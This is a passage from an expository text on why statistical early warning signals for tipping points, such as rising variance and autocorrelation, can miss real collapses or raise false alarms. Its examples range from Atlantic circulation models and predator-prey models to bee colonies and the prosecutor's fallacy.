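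The 2°C figure should not be read as a forecast. To correct for a model bias that makes the circulation too stable, van Westen and colleagues added a large, constant flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic, close to the amount at which the circulation collapses in this model without any warming. With less added fresh water, the circulation recovered under a mid-range emissions scenario that otherwise made it collapse. Jenny Mecking, an oceanographer not involved in the study, told Live Science that the study was not enough on its own to establish a safe rate of increase (*The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*).

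The collapse also differs from the textbook model, in which λ changes independently of the system, because the ocean's own temperature affects how much fresh water it receives. Van Westen and colleagues reproduced the dependence on speed in a five-box ocean model. Under slow warming, the inflow of fresh water fell early enough to keep the circulation from reaching a bifurcation, but under fast warming it fell too late and the system crossed the bifurcation, even though a stable circulation existed at the final temperature. The researchers do not know whether the real circulation has a bifurcation under warming.

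Rapid warming also limits which warning signs are valid. One common measure of the circulation's stability, the fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, is meaningful only when the ocean is near equilibrium. Van Westen and colleagues instead tracked the exchange of heat and fresh water at the surface of the North Atlantic, and dated the onset of collapse to when this exchange began, on balance, to make the surface water lighter. In the runs that collapsed, the sinking that this exchange could sustain fell almost to zero about a century before the circulation became very weak, but by then the collapse had already begun.

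## Silent bifurcations and shifts without a bifurcation

A system can approach a bifurcation slowly, under weak and steady noise, and still show no warning in the recorded data. Its recovery from disturbances does slow along one direction, but the measured variable barely reflects this, or the disturbances barely push the system in that direction. Other abrupt shifts occur without a gradual loss of stability, so even a complete record of every variable would show no slowing.

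### A steady variable that hides a slow one

Suppose that X follows dx/dt = a − x² plus noise and nears its bifurcation as a falls from 1 to 0. A second variable, Y, fluctuates around zero with a constant recovery rate and has nothing to do with the bifurcation. The instrument records a mixture of the two:

Z = cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

Here θ is the angle between the measured direction and the direction that slows down. At 0° the instrument records X alone, and at 90° it records Y alone. If independent noise drives the two variables, then

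variance of Z = cos²θ · σ²/(4√a) + sin²θ · (variance of Y)

Only the first term grows. In one illustration, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen count a signal as detectable once an indicator rises 50% above its starting level. The table applies that threshold to a case where X and Y start with equal variance and σ is 0.1.

| Angle | Distance covered when the variance has risen 50% | Mean escape time at that point |
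|---|---|---|
| 0° | 56% | Practically infinite |
| 60° | 89% | 180,000 |
| 70° | 96% | About 100 |
| 80° | 99.7% | Almost no barrier left |

At 70° the warning is already useless, because the system will probably escape by chance before anyone can fill a window of several hundred measurements.

An analyst who mistakes Z for X will also misjudge the distance to the bifurcation. In a pure saddle-node, a 50% rise in variance means that 44% of the distance remains. If Z lies at 60° to X, the same rise means that only 11% remains, a quarter of the analyst's estimate. The argument also holds with more steady variables, since their combined contribution to the variance stays constant, as Y's does.

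Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also consider systems with inertia, which can overshoot and swing back. The variance of the position still goes to infinity at the bifurcation, but the variance of the velocity stays constant, so someone who records only velocity gets no signal. Strong friction leaves the autocorrelation of the position little room to rise. With a friction coefficient of 5 and one measurement per time unit, it is already 0.71 when the valley has a curvature of 2, and it reaches 0.92 when the curvature has fallen to 0.5.

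Coloured noise, in which successive disturbances resemble each other, makes the variance rise faster than independent disturbances do. But it also makes the measurements more strongly correlated, so the analyst needs longer windows to estimate the variance. The slower rise under independent disturbances may therefore be easier to detect.

### Shared noise that reverses the signal

A storm or a hot summer usually affects several parts of a system at once. Morr, Boers and Ashwin showed in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points* (2024) that such shared noise can make both indicators fall as a bifurcation approaches.

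In their example, Y recovers at a fixed rate of 1, while the recovery rate λ of X falls towards zero. One source of noise drives both variables, with strength 1 on X and 2 on Y, and X also receives weak noise of its own. The instrument records the difference between them, (X − Y)/√2, which has the variance

0.2525/λ + 1 − 2/(1 + λ)

When λ falls from 2 to 0.6, the variance drops from 0.46 to 0.17 and the autocorrelation from 0.47 to 0.15. An analyst would conclude that the system was becoming more stable, although it had covered 91% of the distance to the bifurcation. The variance does not return to its starting value until the system has covered about 99% of that distance.

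A shared kick pushes X and Y in the same direction, so part of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. As X slows down, its response to each kick lasts longer and cancels more of Y's response. Very close to the bifurcation, X's own fluctuations dominate and both indicators rise.

Morr and colleagues confirmed the fall in simulations of a full saddle-node, where four more elaborate indicators also moved in the wrong direction. They proved that whenever the two variables share noise, some mixture of them will be misleading in this way. The effect may be too brief to matter, depending on the noise strengths and recovery rates. Measuring X alone avoids the problem, but few people who study natural systems can choose their variables so freely.

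### Silent catastrophes

The examples so far use abstract variables. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found the same problem in a published model of a predator and its prey. J is the number of juvenile prey, A the number of adult prey and P the number of predators:

dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − mP

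Predators eat only adults (A), and crowded juveniles (J) mature more slowly. The predator death rate m is the slowly rising condition. Predator numbers are steady only if A = m, and juvenile numbers are then steady only if m = J/(1 + J²) + 0.05J. As J grows, the right-hand side rises to 0.553, then dips. When m exceeds 0.553, the steady state disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation and the predators collapse.

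Boerlijst and colleagues raised m in small steps and simulated 60,000 time units at each, so they had plenty of data. The predators showed no warning signal, even though they were the population about to collapse, and neither did the adult prey. The juveniles showed a clear signal when random disturbances hit the juvenile death rate or all three death rates independently. When the disturbances hit only the adults, or all three groups identically, no population showed a signal, and autocorrelation fell in all three.

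Both results follow from the equations. At the bifurcation, the slow direction consists of a change in juveniles, a change about a tenth as large in predators, and no change in adults. Slow recovery therefore appears almost entirely in the juveniles. Disturbing the adults does not push the system in this direction, because an extra adult produces more juveniles but also feeds more predators, and the two effects cancel.

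This matters for fisheries, where monitoring often covers only older fish. Boerlijst and colleagues also found silent collapses at the model's other bifurcation and in a more complex published model. They concluded that such collapses are not extremely rare, but how common they are in real ecosystems is unknown.

### Finding the slow direction

One remedy is to find the slow direction and measure along it. Lohmann and Gottwald do this with a diffusion map, an algorithm that arranges a large sample of observed states according to how easily the system moves between them. Near a bifurcation, the map's first coordinate should follow the slow direction. They estimate this coordinate from the data closest to the suspected transition, then calculate it for older data. If it varies much more in the recent data, the valley has probably become shallower.

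They tested the method on an ocean model with almost a million variables, in which meltwater eventually shuts down the Atlantic overturning circulation. They ran it for 33,000 years at each of four fixed levels of meltwater and summarised the results in 83 variables. Between the first level and the last, the variance of deep North Atlantic salinity, the best single variable, rose about 12-fold, while the variance of a salinity pattern derived from the diffusion map rose 21-fold.

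But the correct direction came first in the map only at the last level, just before the collapse. At levels further from the collapse, the slowest movement in the model was an unrelated cooling of the deep ocean that began with cold bursts in the Southern Ocean. Lohmann and Gottwald acknowledge that a reliable warning may therefore be possible only when there is already a substantial risk of escape by chance. The method also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery, and they doubt that this holds for polar ice sheets.

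An analyst can avoid waiting by knowing in advance where the system would cross into the other state. In the landscape picture, this is the lowest point on the ridge, called the edge state. The analyst can then monitor the variables that change most between the present state and the edge state. For the ocean model, Lohmann and Lucarini had calculated the edge state in an earlier study, and it was unusually cold and fresh in the deep Atlantic. Calculating it for a real ocean would take a good model, which generic warning signals were meant to make unnecessary.

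The choice of variable also affects forecasts of when a system will tip. Lohmann and Gottwald made such forecasts by extrapolating the autocorrelation in a simulation with two variables, x and y. Using x + y gave an accurate date once the system was close enough to the bifurcation. Extrapolating the early trend in y gave a date far too late, and x − y gave no usable forecast before chance escape became likely.

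Sometimes the timing of events gives a better warning than the level of a variable. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that a slow seasonal cycle pushes back and forth between two valleys. If the cycle weakens too much, the system stops jumping and stays in one valley. The fraction of a disturbance that survives a full cycle is the obvious indicator, but it stays so close to zero that noise hides any change in it. The timing of the jumps gave the strongest warning. As the cycle weakens, each jump comes closer to the seasonal peak, because only the peak is still strong enough to cause it.

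### Shocks from outside

Some shifts happen without any gradual change beforehand. In the double-well landscape, the system rests at −1 and the ridge is at 0. A single push of 0.9 leaves the system short of the ridge, and it returns to −1, but a push of 1.1 carries it over. The records before the two pushes are the same, so no statistic calculated from them could predict which push was coming.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* includes overly large shocks among the cases in which no early warning is possible. In ordinary noise-induced escape, everyday fluctuations help an analyst estimate the risk, but a hurricane or a newly introduced disease may have no counterpart in the record. The usual indicators can still be of some use. They can show that the valley is becoming shallower and the ridge closer, so that a smaller shock would be enough to tip the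 system, but they cannot predict when a shock will arrive.

### Crises of chaotic attractors

The theory of critical slowing down starts from a resting state, but some systems never settle into one. A chaotic system moves irregularly without repeating itself, yet stays within a limited range of states called a chaotic attractor. A basin boundary, equivalent to the ridge, separates the states that lead to this range from those that lead elsewhere. As conditions change, the range may expand until it touches the boundary. The system can then leave, and the chaotic attractor no longer exists as a permanent regime. Mathematicians class this event, called a boundary crisis, as a global bifurcation because it depends on how distant parts of the landscape fit together, not on a resting state losing its stability.

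A simple population model shows why the usual signals can be missing:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

x is the population as a share of the most that its habitat can hold, and r is its growth rate. The highest value that x can reach is r/4. If x ever exceeds 1, the next value is negative, which means extinction. The crisis therefore comes at r = 4. At exactly that value, the population swings across the whole range from 0 to 1 and its lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, so there is no sign of slowing on the very edge of extinction.

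Hastings and Wysham published the best-known ecological example in 2010. They simulated a food chain of three species that migrate among six patches of habitat. According to *Early warning signals*, all three species coexisted chaotically while random variation in the environment was low. A slight increase in that variation drove the top predator to extinction, and the rest of the system shifted to a regular cycle. No population's variance or skewness (the lopsidedness of its distribution) changed as the system approached the shift.

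The UC Davis press release *Climate systems can tip without warning, ecologist says* applied the result to the climate, although the study modelled an ecosystem. In another chaotic model, by Schreiber, the variance of a prey population fell as rising predation brought the population closer to extinction.

### Transients that end by themselves

A population can survive for many generations after crossing the crisis point. In the population model with r slightly above 4, only a narrow range of values around x = 0.5 leads to extinction, and the population survives until it happens to land there. This takes about 30 generations on average at r = 4.01 and about 300 at r = 4.0001, and until then the population looks like one that could persist forever.

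Such temporary behaviour is called a transient. Here the transient ends while r is constant, so someone looking for a recent environmental change to explain the extinction would find nothing relevant, or might blame a coincidental one. The risk per generation is also nearly constant, as in noise-induced escape. Chekroun and Lucarini note that these transients can last for any length of time, which makes a useful warning signal for a crisis in a complex system extremely hard to define.

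Long transients can occur without chaos. After a saddle-node bifurcation, the system still moves slowly past the former location of the stable state, which researchers call a ghost. In the equation dx/dt = a − x², the passage takes about π/√|a| time units when a is slightly negative, or about 99 units at a = −0.001. A system can also linger near an unstable state that attracts it from some directions and repels it in others. In both cases, the system may appear stable while it is already moving away.

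### No signal, or no measurement?

All of these shifts count as missed events if no warning preceded them. We can separate them by asking whether a perfect record of every variable would have shown recovery slowing before the shift.

| Case | Slower recovery in a perfect record? | What an observer could have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Steady variable masks the slow one | Yes | The slow variable, or a mixture closer to it |
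| Shared noise cancels out | Yes | A different mixture |
| Silent catastrophe, juveniles disturbed | Yes | The number of juveniles |
| Silent catastrophe, only adults disturbed | No | Recovery after a deliberate change in juvenile numbers |
| Passage past a ghost | Yes, before the bifurcation | The slow variable, early enough |
| Large external shock | No | The source of the shock |
| Crisis of a chaotic attractor | No | How close the chaotic range is to the boundary |
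| Chaotic transient under constant conditions | No | The average time to collapse |

The silent catastrophe with disturbed adults falls between the two groups. The system has lost stability, but its natural fluctuations don't show this, so passive monitoring fails however many variables it covers. An experimenter could still detect the slow recovery by adding or removing juveniles. For a crisis, a simple measurement may be useful if the boundary is known. In the population model, the highest peaks rise towards 1 as r approaches 4, while the autocorrelation gives no warning.

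Sorting a real shift into one of these rows is harder. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* provides a classification tree that separates transitions by whether researchers should expect critical slowing down. Some branches require a plot of the system's state against the condition driving it. An analyst who has only a time series of the state may be unable to tell whether better measurements would have helped.

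## Warning signals before smooth change, or before nothing

Many gradual, reversible changes lower the recovery rate λ and so produce the same signals as an approaching saddle-node bifurcation. The signals can also rise while λ stays constant if the noise, the instruments or the trend in the data changes.

### Slower recovery without a jump

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested this with a classic model of grazed vegetation:

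dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure and K is the most vegetation the land can support. The first term is growth and the second is what the animals eat. With K = 10, the vegetation collapses from about 4.8 to 0.4 when c reaches a saddle-node bifurcation at 2.60. With K = 5.2, it declines steeply but without a jump. With K = 2, it thins out gradually and there is no bifurcation.

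Recovery still slows in the gradual case. For K = 2, the recovery rate at a steady amount of vegetation V is

λ = V − 1 + (2 − V)/(V² + 1)

Without grazing, the vegetation V is 2 and its recovery rate λ is 1. When grazing pressure c reaches 1, V has fallen to 1 and λ to 0.5, its lowest value. If the noise is constant, this slower recovery doubles the variance and raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.61. Heavier grazing would only thin the vegetation further, and recovery would speed up again, but an analyst whose record ended at c = 1 might expect a collapse.

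Kéfi and colleagues simulated all three cases and found that both indicators rose in each, though less steeply in the gradual case. However, a modest rise could also be the early part of a large one, so it is not reassuring.

Recovery can even slow to a standstill without a catastrophe. If the animals eat a fixed share of the vegetation, so that the loss is cV, the steady state is V = K(1 − c) and the recovery rate is λ = 1 − c. As c approaches 1, the vegetation declines smoothly to nothing and λ falls to zero. The point c = 1 is a transcritical bifurcation, where two states exchange stability. The indicators also peak at a Hopf bifurcation where predators and prey begin to cycle.

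The average state may help distinguish these cases. According to Kéfi and colleagues, it usually changes little before a saddle-node bifurcation, moves clearly towards zero before a transcritical bifurcation, and shows fading oscillations before a Hopf bifurcation.

### Sea ice that disappears smoothly

Arctic sea ice is a well-known candidate for tipping, because dark open water absorbs more sunlight than ice. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) simulated its loss on an idealised ocean-covered planet with seasons and random weather. As the planet warmed, the September ice area shrank steadily to zero, without a bifurcation or any acceleration. Its autocorrelation nevertheless rose markedly, while its variance fell. Some earlier studies had treated rising autocorrelation alone as sufficient warning, and by that standard this was a false alarm. When Wagner and Eisenman cooled the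 same planet instead, both indicators rose before it abruptly froze over.

They traced the false alarm to heat capacity, using a simpler equation:

C · dT/dt = −B · T + weather

T is the distance from the equilibrium temperature, C is the effective heat capacity and B measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat. The recovery rate is B/C. In the model, C is five times as large for open ocean as for ice and B stays the same, so the recovery time lengthens from about one year to five when open ocean replaces ice. The autocorrelation between successive years rises from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−1/5) = 0.82. But a larger heat capacity also weakens the effect of each weather disturbance, and the variance drops to a fifth.

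A change in B, the extra heat a planet radiates per degree of warming, can raise both indicators. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so B is proportional to the cube of that temperature and shrinks as the planet cools. Cooling from 273 to 250 kelvin reduces B by 23%, which makes both the variance and the recovery time about 30% larger. Wagner and Eisenman simulated such a planet without the effect of ice on absorbed sunlight, and both indicators rose even though the nearest bifurcation was at absolute zero.

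### Disturbances that last longer

In all these examples, recovery does slow down. But longer-lasting disturbances, such as longer droughts, can raise both indicators even when recovery has not slowed. Stronger noise raises only the variance.

Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, analysed noise that fades at a rate k instead of vanishing at once. If s is its strength, then

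variance = s²/(2λk(λ + k))

Swapping λ and k leaves both this formula and the autocorrelation unchanged. Suppose s, λ and k all start at 1. If λ falls to 0.25, the variance rises from 0.25 to 1.6 and the autocorrelation from 0.74 to 0.92. If k falls to 0.25 instead, the two indicators rise just as much, although the system is as stable as before. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) reports the same kind of false signal in systems that extend over space.

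### Better instruments and missing data

Measurement errors lower the measured autocorrelation because they are usually unrelated from one reading to the next. Suppose that a forest's true fluctuations have a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.5. An old satellite adds errors with a variance of 1, and its replacement adds errors with a variance of 0.25. After the switch, the measured variance falls from 2 to 1.25 and the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.25 to 0.40, even though the forest hasn't changed.

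Long satellite records often combine data from several instruments, a problem Smith et al. (2023) examine in *Resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*. One remedy is to analyse each instrument's data separately. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest* (2023) did this with four data sets and still found evidence of declining resilience in the Amazon.

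Ocean records have similar problems. Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints of the Atlantic*, warn that the pattern of missing data, the biases and the uncertainties change over time in most data sets. Filling the gaps can make matters worse because interpolated values necessarily resemble their neighbours, which raises the autocorrelation (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*).

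### Trends left in the data

In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) generated 12 smooth curves that could not contain a critical transition. The curves had six shapes, including straight lines, exponentials and S-curves, each in a growing and a declining version. They added random noise and calculated standard deviation and autocorrelation in sliding windows without detrending. Both indicators rose in seven of the 12 curves when the noise had a constant size, and in four when it was proportional to the value.

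Most of the affected curves became steeper over time. One followed (t/10,000)² for 10,000 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. It rose by only 0.0025 in the first 500-step window but by almost 0.1 in the last, so the standard deviation within the window increased from 0.01 to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation from about zero to 0.9.

Every detrending method that Jäger and Füllsack tried removed the false signals, but subtracting each window's average did not, because the slope remained. In global surface temperature, both indicators also rose in the raw data but not after detrending. The standard procedure already includes detrending, so their result is mainly a warning to analysts who skip it.

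But detrending can cause errors too. Smith and colleagues simulated a system that had a seasonal cycle and was losing stability. They found that common ways of removing the cycle substantially biased the estimated recovery rate.

### Signals as measures of resilience

Many researchers accept that the signals are not specific to catastrophes but defend them as measures of resilience, which *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes as a system's ability to withstand outside influences. Kéfi and colleagues similarly hold that the signals show a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbances, whatever happens next.

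Some direct evidence supports this reading. Researchers have compared recovery rates inferred from variance and autocorrelation with the recoveries that satellites observed after abrupt damage to vegetation. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest* reports that the two agreed well enough to support the indicators on a global scale.

However, slower recovery does not always mean greater sensitivity. In the simple sea-ice equation, a lasting push of size F shifts the temperature by F/B, whatever the heat capacity. After the ice has gone, the temperature takes five times as long to recover, but a lasting push shifts it by the same amount as before, and a brief push shifts it less. The recovery rate can also stay the same while the ridge sinks, as described earlier.

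The resilience reading also implies that fragile systems should show stronger signals than healthy ones. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* tested this on ten bee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and the other five were treated and survived. Indicators rose in both groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trend in variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with measurements every 20 minutes. The trend in autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. A falling average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with 20-minute data, which fits the transcritical bifurcation in the researchers' colony models. Ten hives are too few for firm conclusions, and temperature is only a rough guide to a colony's strength.

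An analyst who can rule out changes in noise, measurement and trend can conclude from rising indicators only that the measured variable recovers more slowly from small disturbances than it used to. Slower recovery may be a good reason to monitor the system more closely or look for the cause, but it does not establish that another stable state exists, or that a change would be abrupt or hard to reverse. Kéfi and colleagues list other evidence that could, such as past jumps, measurements that cluster around separate states, or a known mechanism that can sustain two states. Whether a warning justifies costly action also depends on the base rate.

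### Checks on a rising signal

A common safeguard is to require variance and autocorrelation to rise together. The table shows the result of this test for the cases above and for one real approach to a saddle-node bifurcation as noise weakens.

| What is happening | Variance | Autocorrelation | Bifurcation with a jump ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual thinning of grazed vegetation | Rises | Rises | No |
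| Smooth loss of sea-ice area | Falls | Rises | No |
| Stronger noise | Rises | Unchanged | No |
| Longer-lasting noise | Rises | Rises | No |
| More accurate instrument | Falls | Rises | No |
| Steepening trend left in the data | Rises | Rises | No |
| Saddle-node approaching, noise weakening | May fall | Rises | Yes |

The rule identifies three of the six false alarms but can also reject the real warning. The real warning comes from a simulation by Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*. They moved the system towards a saddle-node bifurcation while reducing the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06, which hid the expected rise in variance. Estimating the restoring force and the noise separately revealed the loss of stability. This method assumes that the random kicks are independent, and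 they used 1,000 measurements per window.

Some analysts convert variance and autocorrelation into two estimates of the recovery rate and treat agreement between them as confirmation. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) proved in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* that this agreement is weak evidence, because the variance-based estimate requires the noise strength, which analysts calculate using the autocorrelation. In a record without gaps, how closely the two estimates agree depends mostly on the size of the first data point. Disagreement may be equally uninformative. In satellite data, the estimates agree less well over dense forests, but Liu and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data that matched the real records only in their proportions of missing values.

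A more direct approach is to estimate λ by regression. Near a stable state, the rate of change plotted against the state follows a line with slope −λ. Stronger noise scatters the points more widely but does not change the slope. Smith and colleagues include seasons and trends in the same regression, without removing them first. The method works with gaps and irregular sampling, but measurement errors must be much smaller than the real disturbances. Applying it to global vegetation, they found slower recovery in many ecosystems but could neither confirm nor refute a decline in the Amazon, because the vegetation index they used becomes insensitive in dense, cloudy forest.

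Longer-lasting noise needs a different method, because it also biases a simple regression. Morr and Boers estimate λ and k together, either from the correlations at several time lags or from the strength of fluctuations at different frequencies. The formulas are symmetric in λ and k, so Morr and Boers have to assume that the disturbances fade faster than the system recovers. In 5,000 pairs of simulations with changing noise, both versions distinguished falling from constant λ almost perfectly with the full record of 14,000 points. With only the first 60%, they did less well, but still much better than variance or autocorrelation. Morr and Boers also examined a climate simulation of the Sahara's change from savanna to desert about 6,000 years ago. The estimated λ fell while the persistence of the rainfall disturbances stayed roughly constant, so changing noise was probably not the main cause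 of the rising indicators.

Even an exact value of λ would not show what kind of change is coming. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, identify the type of bifurcation by combining several time series to estimate how the system recovers in different directions and whether it oscillates. They tested the method on three types that can all lead to critical transitions, so it is unclear how well it would recognise a harmless change.

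*Predicting tipping points* describes the remaining difficulty as a catch-22. Once an analyst has confirmed that recovery is slowing, only a detailed model can show whether a major or a minor change is likely, which defeats the purpose of a generic signal. As a compromise, the paper suggests using realistic models to find variables clearly connected to the tipping mechanism, then looking for the signal in observations of those variables.

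## Selection effects that make warnings look reliable

Researchers can find a false alarm only by examining a system that did not tip. Many tests of warning signals instead start with a known collapse and check whether the indicators rose in the record before it. A method can succeed in nearly every such test and still predict collapses poorly, because these tests cannot show how often it gives false alarms.

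### The prosecutor's fallacy

In June 1964, a woman stole a purse in a Los Angeles alley. A witness saw a white woman with a blond ponytail leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who fitted this description. At their trial, the prosecutor assumed a frequency for each trait, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a moustache. The prosecutor multiplied these to get 1 in 12 million and presented the result as the chance that the couple was innocent. The jury convicted them.

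In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968), the judges reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for the frequencies, and multiplying them is valid only if the traits are independent, which beards and moustaches obviously are not. But even a correct figure would have been the wrong probability. It measures how often an innocent couple would match the description, and the jury needed to know how likely a matching couple was to be innocent. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

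P(innocent | match) = P(match | innocent) · P(innocent) / P(match)

Suppose that 12 million couples could have been at the scene and one of them is guilty. The guilty couple matches, and each of the others has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching, so we should expect about one innocent match. Without other evidence, a matching couple is then as likely to be innocent as guilty. In a related calculation, the judges found a chance of over 40% that a second couple in the area fitted the description.

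Studies of past collapses estimate how often a signal precedes a transition, but a forecaster needs to know how often a transition follows a signal. Readers can easily mistake the first for the second. This is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which is confusing the probability of the evidence given a cause with the probability of the cause given the evidence.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 lakes tip, and that warning indicators rise beforehand in 9 of those 10. If the indicators also rise in 30 of the other 90 lakes, only 9 of 39 warnings are correct, or 23%. If they rise in only one of the other 90, 9 of 10 warnings are correct. The records of the 10 lakes that tipped are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from those records alone how reliable the warnings are.

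The bee colonies described earlier are a real example. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* used a steady fall in average temperature as an alarm and set the threshold that best separated colonies that collapsed from those that survived. With measurements every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all five colonies that collapsed and all five that survived. It would have looked perfect in a study of only the collapsed colonies. With daily data, it went off in three of the colonies that collapsed and all five that survived.

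### Chance collapses that look like warnings

Selection can also change the pattern in the records. Abrupt climate shifts picked from historical records might be chance events, and picking them might make them look like events with a warning. Carl Boettiger suggested this to his doctoral supervisor, Alan Hastings, and *prosecutors fallacy* (Boettiger, 2012) describes how the remark became a paper.

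For that paper, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, simulated a population of n individuals in which births and deaths occur at random, with average rates

births = 500n²/(n² + 200²)

deaths = 0.5n + 180

Birth and death rates balance at a stable population of about 504 individuals and at a threshold of about 250, below which deaths outnumber births and the population dies out. Ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 40, so the threshold is about six standard deviations below the stable state. Boettiger and Hastings kept all the parameters fixed, so no bifurcation was approaching and any collapse happened by chance.

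They report that 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed. Elsewhere in the paper they give 20,000 runs and a collapse rate of about 1%, which would fit 266 in 20,000. The code Boettiger published in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* runs 20 batches of 1,000. The total does not affect the main result, which comes from comparing the collapsed runs with a random sample of all runs.

From each collapsed run, they kept the 500 time points just before the collapse, while the population was still above the ridge. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in sliding windows of 250 points and measured the trends with Kendall's tau. In the collapsed runs, tau was skewed towards positive values for both indicators, while the random sample showed no such bias. Many of the collapsed runs would have been mistaken for systems approaching a bifurcation. A different population model, with two stable states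 above zero, produced the same bias.

The bias is only a tendency. *Prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (Boettiger, 2012) describes an early trial in which 129 of 1,000 populations collapsed. Tau ranged from −1 to 1 among both the collapsed and the surviving populations, so a high tau in a single record cannot show whether selection produced it.

### How the escape path creates a trend

The quick climb during a chance escape raises both indicators because its measurements are far from the average and similar to their neighbours. Only the last windows include the climb, so both indicators trend upward.

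A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. A window of 250 measurements with a standard deviation of 40 has a variance of 1,600. If the last 50 measurements instead fall steadily from the average to 250 below it, the variance triples to about 4,800, even though recovery has not slowed.

Measurements must be frequent enough to record the escape. In this model, the population recovers from a small disturbance in about four time units. The paper gives a sampling interval of 50 units, which would miss most of the escape. Boettiger's code, however, samples every 0.1 units, which is often enough for the effect to appear.

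Cutting the record earlier, at the moment when the system last left the bottom of its valley, would remove the bias, as Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge. But an analyst of real data does not know where the bottom is, and the bottom moves if a bifurcation is approaching. An earlier cut would also weaken genuine signals, and a forecaster working in real time does not know which movement will be the escape.

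Most large excursions end without a transition, as in the double-well model. The warnings seem right for these populations, which did collapse, only because the selection removed the harmless excursions.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation to each of the 266 records. One parameter, m, measures how fast the system approaches the bifurcation, and it should be negative if a bifurcation is coming and zero if conditions are constant. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero. Unlike the usual indicators, the model requires the average state, the recovery rate and the noise to change together in a particular way over the whole record, and a brief excursion at the end does not fit this pattern.

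They caution that the bias may also affect the model-based estimate. A method that never gave an alarm would also have passed this test, so it matters how well the estimate performs when a system really is approaching a bifurcation. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they report that the estimate was accurate on simulated populations that violated some of its assumptions. The usual indicators were often unreliable on the same kind of data.

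### Drake's reply

The ecologist John Drake responded in 2013 that the bias might be useful. If rising indicators are more common before a chance transition than at other times, Bayes' theorem implies that seeing them raises the estimated probability of a transition. Drake therefore argued that they could help forecast transitions that researchers had thought unpredictable.

Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, called this interpretation too generous and tested it on a system with nowhere to tip:

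dx = −5x dt + 3.5 dW

This system has a single stable state at zero and fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The analysis covered only the runs that happened to reach −4, using the 1,500 measurements before that moment. Tau was again skewed towards positive values. The pattern therefore precedes large excursions whether or not a transition follows.

They found the same in their population model when they selected runs that fell to 250 individuals. This part of the reply is weaker because 250 is almost exactly at the ridge, and about half of all runs that reach the ridge would then collapse.

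The single-state example shows that the pattern is not evidence of a second state. It does not fully answer Drake when researchers already know that a second state exists, because a large excursion in such a system does raise the risk. But in a model like this one, with constant conditions and independent random steps, the risk depends only on the present population, so someone who knows that population learns nothing more about the risk from the trend in its variance.

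Shi and colleagues calculate this risk directly in their model of algal blooms. For any combination of the model's two variables, they compute the probability that the system reaches the bloom state before it returns to normal, and mark the line where this probability is one half. This makes Drake's idea usable, but only for someone who has a good model and knows the strength of the noise. The warning also lasts no longer than the excursion, and Boettiger and Hastings note that any response would have to be just as quick.

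*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, simulated systems that switched states under strong, constant noise and found no consistent warning signals. A bias that is clear across hundreds of records may therefore help little with any single record.

### Choosing the method after the event

An analyst who already knows when a system tipped can try several windows, filters and indicators and report the combination with the clearest rise. If each of 20 independent analyses had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Different windows on the same record give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a window that shows the expected rise can easily seem like the better choice.

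Like the guide by Dakos and colleagues, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises analysts to try a range of window lengths. This helps if they report the whole range. If they search for the best settings on the real record and apply only those to the artificial records, or surrogates, an ordinary surrogate test does not correct for the search. They have to repeat the search on every surrogate, so that a strong result can arise by chance as easily there as in the real record.

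The choice of past events matters too, as in the regression behind a well-known forecast of an earthquake at Parkfield, California.

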